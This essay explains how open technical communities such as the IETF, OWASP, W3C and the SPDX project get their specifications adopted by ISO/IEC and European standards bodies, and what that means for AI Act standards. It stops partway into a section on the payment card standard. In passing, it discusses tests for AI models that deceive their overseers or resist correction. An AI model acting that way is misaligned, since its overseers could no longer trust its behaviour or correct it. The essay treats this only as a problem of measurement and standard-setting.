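# How open volunteer communities shape formal AI safety standards

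## Formal standards bodies and open technical communities

A technical standard is a written specification for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the format of an email address. AI safety standards deal less with measurements than with procedures. They describe how a developer should look for the risks of an AI system, reduce them, test the result and make sure people can oversee the system. Formal standards bodies are officially recognised organisations that issue standards through national delegations and votes. They are now writing a set of AI safety standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

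The people who first work out the technical content of a standard often do not belong to a formal standards body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join, wrote many of the protocols that computers use to communicate online. OWASP, an equally open group for software security, compiled the list of web-application weaknesses that many security testers use. Formal bodies have at times adopted, cited or rewritten texts from open volunteer communities like these. Whether the same can happen with AI safety depends partly on expertise and partly on rules about who may vote, who owns a text, and when a document acquires legal force.

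### What makes a document a standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law on standard-setting in the EU, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use. Whether a specification qualifies depends on who adopted it, not on its quality or how many people use it. The recognised international bodies are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology) and the International Telecommunication Union. The European bodies are CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications institute ETSI, and each EU country also has its own national standards body.

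An IETF protocol can be used throughout Europe and still count in EU law only as an "ICT technical specification". The Commission may identify such a specification as one that public buyers can refer to in their tenders, provided that the market has accepted it, that it does not conflict with European standards, and that a non-profit professional society, trade association or other membership organisation developed it. This helps the specification in procurement but does not give it the legal privilege that European standards can acquire under the AI Act. A community that wants that privilege for its safety text has to get a formal standards body to adopt it.

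### Countries, committees and experts

The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Companies and individuals take part through these bodies. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) explain in a guide to standard-setting under the AI Act that each national body runs committees that firms, ministries and civil society groups can join, usually for a fee. A national committee decides how the country votes, comments on drafts, and can appoint experts to the groups that write the standards.

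A technical committee, made up of national delegations, votes on which documents to start and when a draft is ready to move on. Working groups of experts under the committee write the text. The main committees for AI are SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that first met in June 2021 and is drafting the standards for the AI Act. The European bodies generally try to build on ISO/IEC texts, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement discourages countries from using their own standards as trade barriers. A paragraph in an SC 42 document may therefore appear later in a European one.

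Some outside organisations can take part in standards work without going through a national body. A committee can admit a liaison organisation, which can see its documents, attend its meetings and contribute, but cannot vote. The EU also funds organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in European standardisation. They are called Annex III organisations, after an annex to the 2012 standardisation regulation (not Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses). Neither kind of organisation can vote on a European AI standard, even if it wrote the whole text. Since a 2022 amendment, the regulation has reserved three decisions for the representatives of national bodies whenever the Commission has ordered the standard: whether to accept the order, whether to open the necessary work items, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the result.

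### Open communities, and the trouble with "volunteer"

A group like the IETF differs most plainly from a committee like JTC 21 in who can join. Anyone with an email address can subscribe to an IETF working group's mailing list and join the discussion. The IETF has no formal membership or national delegations, and people speak as individuals. OWASP projects are about as easy to join. To sit in a JTC 21 working group, a person needs an appointment from a national body or a place through one of the admitted organisations.

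The IETF's work is also easier for outsiders to follow than that of the European committees. The IETF publishes its drafts, meeting minutes and mailing list archives, so a stranger can find out years later who objected to a clause and why. Confidentiality rules bar experts in the European committees from revealing the contents of working drafts or the details of ongoing discussions, according to Pouget and colleagues. Most outsiders first see a European draft at public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments and votes on a complete text.

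Open communities and formal bodies also treat copyright differently. IETF documents are free to read and copy, and their authors license the text to the IETF while keeping their own copyright. OWASP generally publishes under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the material on stated conditions. Formal bodies hold the copyright in their standards and sell most of them, which helps fund the standards system. These differences have to be resolved when text from an open community moves into a formal standard.

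Pay does not distinguish formal standards bodies from open technical communities, since both rely on volunteers. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts in JTC 21's working groups for their time and by default do not cover their travel, though many have employers that cover these costs. A code of conduct obliges the experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, which, as Pouget and colleagues note, may mean setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary, travel and participation fees. Many IETF regulars also work for technology companies and attend on company time. A security engineer could contribute to both an OWASP guide and a JTC 21 draft while on the same salary, unpaid by either organisation. A community is open because of how people join it, its public record, its free texts and how it makes decisions.

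### Consensus and rough consensus

Formal standards bodies and open technical communities both say they decide by consensus, but they mean different things by it. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the common vocabulary ISO and IEC use for standardisation, defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they need not reach unanimity.

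Each qualifier in that definition requires a judgement. An objection must be sustained, so a delegation that complains once and then drops the matter does not block consensus. The objection must also concern a substantial issue and come from an *important* part of the interests concerned, so the objector's standing matters as well as the merit of the point. After the experts reach consensus, the countries vote. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In the European procedure, national bodies comment and vote at public enquiry, then vote again on the revised text. The working group may reject a country's comment, but that country may then vote "no" in the final round. The group may also cut a passage that has drawn too many objections, though Pouget and colleagues point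 out that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, since it has no membership list to establish who could vote. Scott Bradner's *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) defines the quantity only loosely, saying that 51 per cent of a working group is too little and 99 per cent is better than rough. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) shifts the emphasis from numbers to objections. The chair of a working group should ask whether the group has addressed every technical objection, though the group need not accommodate every one. If someone shows that a design will fail under heavy load and nobody can answer, there is no rough consensus, however many people like the design. If the group has considered the problem and has good reasons to live with it, the chair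 can declare rough consensus even if the objector still protests. Resnick says that even five people in favour and a hundred against might be rough consensus, if the hundred have no unanswered argument. Chairs sometimes ask people in a room to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of where they disagree without a show of hands that would look like a vote.

The rules favour a lone expert with a good argument at the IETF, and an organised interest with several national delegations at ISO or CEN. The difference is less clear in practice, because IETF chairs notice how many people support a position, and many working-group experts at ISO change a draft because they are right about it. Not all open communities follow the IETF's rule either. OWASP leaves most decisions about a document to the people who lead the project. But the difference matters when a minority of experts strongly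 holds a concern that the majority finds speculative or expensive to address. Under rough consensus the majority must answer the objection, whereas under the formal definition it must try to reconcile the two positions but can then outvote the minority.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

European standards on AI matter more than most because EU legislators set the required outcome for a product and leave the method to standards. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act does not specify who should judge this or how. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could add a method for judging acceptability, the kinds of expert who should take part, techniques for estimating the remaining risk, and a checklist of known hazards. They doubt that it will contain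 numerical limits. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have decades of measurements, whereas the AI Act covers too many kinds of system with too short a history. Much will depend on expert judgement, and therefore on how the drafters describe the procedure for exercising it.

The process starts with a standardisation request, the European Commission's formal order to European bodies to write standards in support of a law. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for the AI Act in May 2023 and later amended it to match the Act's final text. The amended request covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21's working groups then draft the standards, the national bodies comment and vote on them, and CEN and CENELEC publish them.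 A European standard adopted in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard.

At that point the standard still has no special legal effect. The Commission must first assess whether the text meets the request and complies with the law. In other fields it often hires consultants for this, but for the AI Act it does the assessment itself and comments on drafts along the way. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

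*Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements if it follows a cited standard. This presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard omits a topic, the provider gets no presumption on that topic and has to interpret the Act itself.

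Nobody has to use a harmonised standard. A provider may interpret the law alone, or with the help of an industry guide or an OWASP document, and argue its case to the authorities. But some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied either standards covering all the Act's requirements for such systems or "common specifications". The Commission can write these specifications when standards are missing. A medium-sized manufacturer that has applied neither could have to pay for an external assessment instead of preparing an internal file.

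Under the same amendment, an AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Standards that software developers write for the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore help AI systems meet those requirements.

So far this process has produced little that a company can use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first of the requested standards, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots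 and agents. Developers of those models have a code of practice instead, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

### Two judgments on what a harmonised standard is

A private association writes these standards, and the European Commission attaches legal consequences to them. The EU's highest court needed two cases to determine their legal status.

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a building dispute in Ireland. A builder had laid the floors of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, the building became unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite in the rock and found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, in particular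 on sulphur. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the harmonised standard, since CEN, a private body, had written it.

The Court held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because its provisions settle whether a product enjoys the presumption of conformity. Private authorship did not change this, because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work, the directive on construction products had set its limits, and the standard had legal effects only after publication in the Official Journal. The ability of manufacturers to prove compliance by other means did not change it either. The judges added that member states could not impose extra requirements on products that satisfied the standard. In a contract dispute, however, the standard did not bind an Irish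 court on how or when someone had to prove that the rock was defective.

The case concerned an older directive, but the AI Act uses the same mechanism, so the reasoning should also apply to a cited AI standard. If it does, a sentence that an unpaid expert drafts in a JTC 21 working group can become part of EU law.

Charging people to read harmonised standards is awkward if those standards are law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused in January 2019, saying disclosure would harm commercial interests, including copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling and annulled the Commission's decision, according to *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, a page published by the EU's fundamental rights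 agency (FRA). The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, drawing on *James Elliott* and on the principle that people should be able to know the law they live under.

The judgment's effect on copyright is disputed. On the day of the ruling, CEN and CENELEC issued a statement titled *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). They have an obvious interest in that reading, since their members sell standards, but it is narrowly correct. The Court struck down a refusal of access under the EU's rules on public documents and ordered no one to give up copyright. In a heading in *Is it really all about the money?*, the legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia stated the broader implication that harmonised standards form part of EU law and "should be freely accessible". The two positions are compatible in principle, but a standard is harder to sell when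 customers can get the text free on request. The ruling makes it somewhat less odd for open communities, whose members are used to free texts, to give material to a body that sells it. This applies only to standards that have become part of EU law, so people must still buy an ordinary ISO document on AI.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them to two new dates in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

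AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The timeline from European Parliament Research gives the same two deadlines. Machinery is no longer in this second group. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, machine builders can rely on the ones that JTC 21 writes for the AI Act.

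The dates apply to new systems. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly. The one exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

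## Handing a finished specification to a formal body

An open volunteer community can write a whole standard itself and ask a formal standards body to vote on the text as it stands. For software, the usual body is JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO and IEC created JTC 1 in 1987 because their work on information technology overlapped, as Jaeschke (2023) explains in *Writing a Formal IT Specification for Publication by ISO*. JTC 1 calls such a text a publicly available specification, or PAS. More than 115 international standards have come through the PAS route, according to *Industry*, a page on the ISO/IEC JTC 1 website.

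On 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC replaced the PAS route and the related fast-track procedure with a single "adoption process". The best-known community texts were submitted under the older rules, and the new process keeps much of the structure of those rules.

### Becoming an approved submitter

Under the last edition of the older rules (ISO/IEC, 2024), a community had to apply to JTC 1 for recognition as a submitter before it could hand over a specification. It also had to name the specifications it planned to submit and describe how it would cooperate with JTC 1, how it was constituted and how it handled intellectual property. It could take any legal form, but JTC 1 expected the community's constitution to reflect the openness of its membership and drafting. The submitter had to accept the ISO/IEC patent policy, which asks patent holders to declare whether they will license the patents needed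 to use the standard, either free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

JTC 1's participating countries then had 12 weeks to vote on the application. Recognition lasted two years, with five-year extensions. It lapsed if the organisation submitted nothing within six months, or twelve with permission.

A mailing list cannot sign a copyright agreement or promise to maintain a standard, so many communities work through an organisation that can. The Joint Development Foundation, which joined the Linux Foundation in 2019, fills this role for open-source projects. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, by its executive director, Newberry (2023), describes the foundation as the interface between a project and ISO/IEC JTC 1. JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025) lists 18 current submitters, including the foundation, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the software consortium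 OASIS and the Eclipse Foundation, but not OWASP or the IETF. The Linux Foundation itself is listed as a former submitter because its recognition expired in 2008.

The submitter had to send an explanatory report with each specification. The report had to cover the text's quality, the consensus behind it, its fit with existing standards and the plans for maintaining it.

### The vote, the comments and the upkeep

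JTC 1 sent the submitted text to the national bodies as a draft international standard, skipping the stages in which a committee would normally propose, write and revise a document. The national bodies had eight weeks to translate the draft and twelve to vote on it. Approval required the usual threshold for an ISO draft.

If the vote succeeded and the comments were purely editorial, the text could go straight to publication. Otherwise, JTC 1 called a meeting at least ten weeks after circulating the comments. The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and the national bodies present settled it by consensus or, failing that, by majority. Any substantive change required another eight-week vote. On these figures, an uncontroversial text took about five months from the start of translation to the end of voting, and a disputed one took at least nine.

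The submitter could withdraw the text at any time before publication and could ask at the outset that nobody change it. JTC 1 guarantees on its website that the result "will not diverge from the external organization's documents without its consent". When W3C joined the scheme in 2010, Linux Today reported in the headline of *W3C Accepted as an ISO/IEC PAS Submitter* that it had done so on a "take it or leave it" basis.

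After publication, JTC 1 was formally responsible for the standard but could designate the submitter's group to maintain it if JTC 1's representatives could take part. The stated aim was to keep the ISO text and the community's text from diverging.

### Ecma's fast track, and the rules since October

Ecma International is an industry association in Geneva whose standards include the one for JavaScript. Its member companies vote on its standards, so it is not a formal standards body with national delegations. However, as a JTC 1 liaison organisation in the highest category, it could propose existing documents for the fast track, as could any country participating in JTC 1.

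Fast-track texts faced the same ballot and comment meeting as PAS texts, but the vetting beforehand was different. On the PAS route, countries examined the organisation before they saw its document. On the fast track, the document could come from any source, and the rules let the proposer set the criteria for choosing it. The fast track through Ecma therefore suited a group that had no PAS submitter status but could persuade Ecma's members to adopt its text first. Microsoft used it for Office Open XML, a document format whose ISO vote became notorious.

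Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that the new process would speed up publication where suitable content already existed and that proposals must address a clear gap. The detailed procedure in ISO/IEC (2026) keeps recognised submitters, but they now apply to the relevant committee, which could be SC 42 for an AI text. The committee votes on the application for eight weeks, and approval needs a two-thirds majority. It then holds an extra four-week vote, with the same threshold, on whether to start the adoption. Participating countries and top-category liaison organisations may still propose a document from any source if its owner agrees.

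The larger change is that the new procedure has no meeting to negotiate amendments. If a text passes the ballot but the comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption ends. The text can then go through ordinary committee drafting, unless its owner ruled that out in advance. Less urgent comments wait for a later revision. A country that dislikes one clause can no longer negotiate over it during adoption, so the new procedure probably favours texts that provoke few objections even more than the old one did.

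### SPDX, from a licence checklist to an ISO standard

SPDX is a format for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components with their origins and licences. Its use of the PAS route is unusually well documented.

- **2010 to 2016.** The project started as a way for companies to check the licences of the open-source code they used. OMG, a consortium that later merged its own work with SPDX, dates version 1.0 to August 2011 and version 2.1 to 2016.
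- **May 2020.** JTC 1 recognised the Joint Development Foundation as a submitter, as the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation recognized as an ISO/IEC JTC 1 PAS submitter* (2020) announced.
- **June 2020.** The foundation put forward SPDX 2.2, according to TFiR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*.
- **8 December 2020 to 2 March 2021.** National bodies voted on version 2.2.1, on the dates that ISO/IEC (2020) printed on the draft.
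- **24 August 2021.** ISO and IEC published the text as ISO/IEC (2021) 5962.
- **August 2022 to 2024.** The community released version 2.3 and then 3.0, which extended the format to datasets and AI models.
- **16 March to 8 June 2026.** National bodies voted on version 3.0. By then the community had already offered a release candidate of version 3.1 for review, as SPDX reported on its website.

SPDX's first passage through ISO took about 14 months from submission to publication, after ten years of work on the format. SPDX's *Differences between V2.2.1 and V2.2* describes the submitted version as the earlier one reformatted for ISO, with "no technical differences". The editors added opening clauses, renumbered the chapters and relabelled the annexes with letters instead of Roman numerals.

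By that time many companies depended on the format. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021) is a promotional press release, but it names specific users. Microsoft had chosen SPDX for the software it produces, and Wind River had been giving customers bills of materials in the format for eight years. The national bodies were confirming a format that large suppliers already used, and one country's no vote would not have ended its use.

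### OpenChain and the accessibility guidelines

OpenChain was the foundation's first submission, in May 2020, and was approved faster. ISO and IEC published it that December as ISO/IEC 5230:2020. This edition corresponds to OpenChain 2.1, which kept the substance of version 2.0. OpenChain is more like an AI safety standard than SPDX is, because it sets requirements for how an organisation behaves. A company must have a written policy on open-source licences, assign responsibilities, train the staff involved and keep evidence that it reviews what it ships. Evidently, a process standard can also become a formal standard by this route. But OpenChain lets a company decide how much legal risk to accept, and few companies had reason to object to a routine that their lawyers already wanted.

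W3C's accessibility guidelines, known as WCAG, deal with a more political subject, which is how to make websites usable for people with disabilities. For instance, images should have text descriptions that software can read aloud. W3C is less open than the IETF because its member organisations pay fees, but it publishes its drafts and takes comments from anyone. It finished WCAG 2.0 in December 2008 and became a submitter in October 2010. W3C's *Selection Process* explains that it had over 150 finished specifications and needed a way to choose which to submit, but the accessibility guidelines were in one of its first two packages. ISO and IEC published them unchanged as ISO/IEC 40500 in October 2012, almost four years after W3C finished them. Most of that time passed before W3C had a text in the ballot.

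The guidelines also entered EU law through EN 301 549, a European standard on accessible digital products that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI wrote at the European Commission's request. Its first edition, in 2014, built on WCAG 2.0. W3C published WCAG 2.1 in June 2018, and a new edition of EN 301 549 adopted its requirements that August. In December the Commission cited this edition in the Official Journal, which gave public-sector websites that followed it a presumption of conformity with the EU's web accessibility directive. The ISO standard kept WCAG 2.0 until October 2025, when a new edition adopted WCAG 2.2.

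The European drafters took the newer text directly from W3C. ISO's approval may have helped the guidelines' reputation in the early years, but the version that mattered in European law from 2018 had never been through an ISO ballot. The same reasoning applies to a group that wants its AI safety text to count under the AI Act. Adoption by JTC 1 would not give the text legal effect in the EU, and a European committee could use it without waiting for JTC 1.

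### CycloneDX and the Ecma alternative

CycloneDX is OWASP's format for bills of materials. It does much the same job as SPDX but grew out of security work, where people most need to know which components have known weaknesses. OWASP was not an approved submitter, and the project went to Ecma, where a technical committee worked on the text with people from the project. The community released version 1.6 in April 2024, and Ecma adopted it as ECMA-424 in June. Ecma could adopt it so quickly because the committee had begun work before the release.

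Ecma lets anyone download its standards without charge, which suits a community like OWASP. The drawback is that no country has voted on an Ecma standard, which may not matter to a company choosing a format but does matter to a public authority that must refer to formal standards. To become an ISO/IEC standard, CycloneDX would need a separate ballot of national bodies. Under the October rules, its sponsors would also have to identify a gap for it to fill, which could be difficult because ISO/IEC 5962 already covers bills of materials. The two communities have kept their formats partly connected, as SPDX 3.0 includes an extension for carrying CycloneDX properties.

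### What made these texts easy to adopt

All four communities had a stable version that companies or public bodies were already using before they asked for recognition. Each also had a legal entity that could settle copyright questions and take responsibility for the text. SPDX, OpenChain and CycloneDX avoided disputes over values almost entirely because they dealt with technical questions, such as how to record the origin of a software library, though people can argue about those for years too.

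The accessibility guidelines did raise that question, since someone has to pay for the captions and the redesign. W3C responded by defining three levels of conformance, A, AA and AAA. The guidelines describe what each level requires, and legislators decide which one to impose. European legislators in effect chose AA for public websites. This division of labour may be the most useful precedent for AI safety, where experts might agree on how to grade a safeguard long before they agree on which grade a developer needs.

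However, four successes are weak evidence of a new applicant's chances. JTC 1's 2025 list also contains 17 former submitters. Some merged or closed, and others let their recognition expire.

### Frozen versions, paywalls and control

A formal standard stays fixed while the community goes on correcting its text. After ISO and IEC published SPDX 2.2.1, the project found contradictions about which fields were optional, and the machine-readable schema lacked some required fields. The community made the repairs by issuing a new version, and SPDX's *Differences between V2.2.2 and V2.2.1* lists them, but buyers of the ISO edition still had the old text. ISO can issue corrections, but a new version of the format needs a new ballot, and SPDX 3.0 did not reach one until almost five years after the first ISO edition. That delay is tolerable for a list of software components, but a test for dangerous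 behaviour in AI models could be useless after a delay that long.

The price of ISO's versions is a smaller problem than it looks. ISO offered the draft of SPDX 3.0 for 135 Swiss francs, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962* (2026) listed it in Germany from €154.60, but the community gives away its own version. In *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, mdolan (2021) noted that a submitter can keep publishing the original. mdolan added that ISO moves PAS standards to a free list after a delay and had already done so with OpenChain. The paywall mainly affects people who need the exact ISO wording, such as auditors. Outside money can sometimes remove it. *Key digital identity players partner to make ISO/IEC mDL, credential standards free* (Burt, 2026) describes a partnership that did this for the mobile driving licence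 standards.

Control over revisions is harder to settle. Under both the old and new processes, the originating organisation keeps the copyright in its own version, while ISO and IEC publish theirs under their own terms. Either the committee or the originator can maintain the standard. If the originator does, it must repeat the whole adoption process for each revision it proposes. If the committee does, the standard may keep its name but come to include content the community did not choose. The SPDX team announced in 2021 that it would keep developing the format in the open, and it has done so, leaving the ISO edition behind.

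JTC 1 had recognised Sun Microsystems as a submitter so that the company could standardise its programming language Java. In January 1999 the committee approved a revised guide to the process, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *The Transposition of Publicly Available Specifications into International Standards* (1999). Sun objected to giving up control over maintenance and took Java to Ecma instead, then withdrew it from there in a dispute over copyright. Java became one of the world's most widely used languages without either body's approval. A small safety group that needs formal approval has much less bargaining power than the owner of a successful specification, who can withdraw it.

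### Which AI safety texts could go this way

SPDX 3.0 has come furthest. The draft that ISO/IEC (2026) put to the vote contains an "AI profile", a set of fields for describing an AI model. A supplier can record how the model was trained, its known limitations, how autonomously it acts and how much energy it uses. Another field rates safety risk at one of four levels, from low to serious, based on the European Commission's general method for assessing product risks. The format lets suppliers record the result of an assessment but includes no method for detecting that a model deceives its overseers, so a supplier could fill in every field correctly for a badly misaligned system.

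Other candidates meet some of the conditions. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, publishes AILuminate, a versioned benchmark of how often chatbots give hazardous answers. The benchmark has users and a legal entity behind it, but MLCommons keeps some of the test prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. A publicly available specification could therefore contain only the method and the hazard categories. OWASP is also an established organisation, but it continually revises its guidance on AI security.

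Specifications on alignment concerns are further from being ready to submit. Researchers are still changing their methods for detecting deception or resistance to correction as the models change, and they disagree about what a negative result proves. Few organisations outside the AI companies and specialist institutes run such tests. A ballot that doesn't allow negotiation over amendments is a poor way to decide how much evidence of good behaviour is enough.

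Reporting formats look more promising. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) began as an OASIS format for security advisories, the notices that tell users about a software weakness and its remedy. ISO and IEC adopted it in February 2025. They could adopt a common format for reporting AI incidents or alignment test results in the same way, once several developers use it. Such a format would let people compare findings without first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. The people who write it would not have to found an organisation, since they could bring the text to an existing submitter or persuade a national body to propose it.

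## Becoming the standard through use

SPDX, OpenChain and the accessibility guidelines had many users before ISO and IEC voted on them. A specification with enough users may not need that vote. Engineers call a specification a de facto standard when nearly everyone in a field follows it, even though no formal standards body issued it. The formal bodies then have to decide whether to adopt it, refer to it or continue with their own competing standard.

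### How a specification gets ahead

A developer choosing a specification mainly wants to know whether it works and who else uses it. Software that already implements the specification is better evidence of whether it works than any document. Open communities usually give away the text and often the code, so a developer can test the specification in an afternoon. If the developer finds a fault, the community can publish a fix without waiting for a formal vote.

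Suppose ten AI applications each need to connect to 100 outside tools. Without a shared protocol, developers must write up to 1,000 connectors (10 × 100). With one, each application and tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations (10 + 100). An eleventh application that uses the same protocol can reach all 100 tools immediately. If its developers prefer a different protocol, they have to write 100 connectors or persuade 100 toolmakers to support it. This disadvantage grows as more applications and tools adopt the first protocol, and eventually even a better specification from ISO will struggle to displace it.

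### The internet protocols against OSI

In the 1980s most governments expected computers to communicate through Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that ISO was developing with the CCITT, the international committee for telecommunications standards. The alternative was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols the internet still runs on. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that governments almost everywhere opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology.

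Some of the internet's designers had first tried to work through a formal standards body. In 1975 an international group of researchers under Vint Cerf submitted a protocol to the CCITT, whose telecom engineers rejected it as too risky and untested, according to the historian Russell's *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013). Cerf resigned as chair and went to work with Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop their protocols among a small community of contractors.

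ISO set up its OSI committee in 1977. Its computer engineers wanted packets of data to travel independently, while the telecom engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a telephone call. They settled the dispute by including both, which made OSI larger and harder to build. The overall model became an international standard in 1984. By then ARPA had subsidised adding TCP/IP to popular operating systems, such as the University of California's version of Unix, and had forced its contractors to switch to it on 1 January 1983.

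Even the US government backed OSI. In 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that supported it, starting in August 1990. But in 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the global standard, and the US government dropped its OSI mandate.

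Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. The formal rules admitted every interested party, including IBM, whose representatives steered the discussion to suit the company. Delegates even argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". In *OSI*, a reply on an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) found the account largely accurate but too focused on committee procedure. Chiappa thought TCP/IP's head start in users was "really a Big Deal", since people get more out of a bigger network. The two explanations fit together, because TCP/IP gained users every year that the committees spent negotiating.

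The internet engineers were not always hostile to ISO's work. In 1992 their leaders proposed an OSI protocol as a remedy for the internet's shortage of addresses, and Russell describes hundreds of engineers howling in protest. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders selected it before the community had finished evaluating it. If Crocker is right, the engineers objected more to having the protocol imposed on them than to its coming from ISO.

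One government paid for the early development of TCP/IP and made its contractors use it, which gave the protocol its first large group of users. Its success was therefore not a case of volunteers defeating governments. Few volunteer groups working on AI safety have a similar sponsor.

### The browser makers and HTML

In 2004 W3C was planning to move HTML, the language of web pages, towards a stricter variant called XHTML. WHATWG (the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group) formed that year in response to those plans and to W3C's slow pace, according to a ZDNet report quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019). WHATWG worked on what became HTML5 while W3C's XHTML 2 remained unfinished. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), W3C agreed to work with WHATWG in October 2006 and closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009, but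 in 2012 the two organisations began editing separate versions of HTML5.

WHATWG called its version a "living standard" and revised it continually, while W3C published numbered versions. The conflict peaked in April 2018, when W3C planned to approve version 4.1 of its standard for the DOM, the interface through which a script reads and changes a web page. All four members of WHATWG (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) opposed it, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. W3C had hundreds of other members, yet the version went no further and no browser implemented it.

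The two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May 2019. WHATWG would maintain HTML and the DOM, and W3C would stop publishing its own versions and take WHATWG's drafts through its approval process. Neowin's *W3C and WHATWG agree on single HTML and DOM specs* reproduces the terms. In June 2021, W3C and WHATWG extended the arrangement to further specifications (W3C, 2021). W3C's website now sends readers to WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard.

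W3C is a consortium, not strictly a formal standards body, but it had features that people associate with one, such as broad membership and staged approval. These did not prevent its defeat by the organisations that wrote the browsers.

It is doubtful that a volunteer community won. Anyone can report a problem in WHATWG's text or propose a change without paying, which makes it easier to join than W3C, and outsiders have contributed a good deal that way. But web developers cannot use a volunteer's clause until a browser implements it, while a browser maker can ship a feature before anyone has agreed on the wording. The winners were four browser makers that worked through an open community, and their power came from their products. They also had to become somewhat more formal. W3C dates the start of serious talks to December 2017, after WHATWG had adopted an intellectual property policy.

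### OWASP and the payment card industry

Both of those contests were about how computers exchange information, whereas the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is about protection from harm. It lists what a business must do to protect card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, publishes it, and businesses that accept cards agree in their contracts to follow it. The council is not a formal standards body either, but few shops can refuse its standard because they can't afford to stop taking cards.

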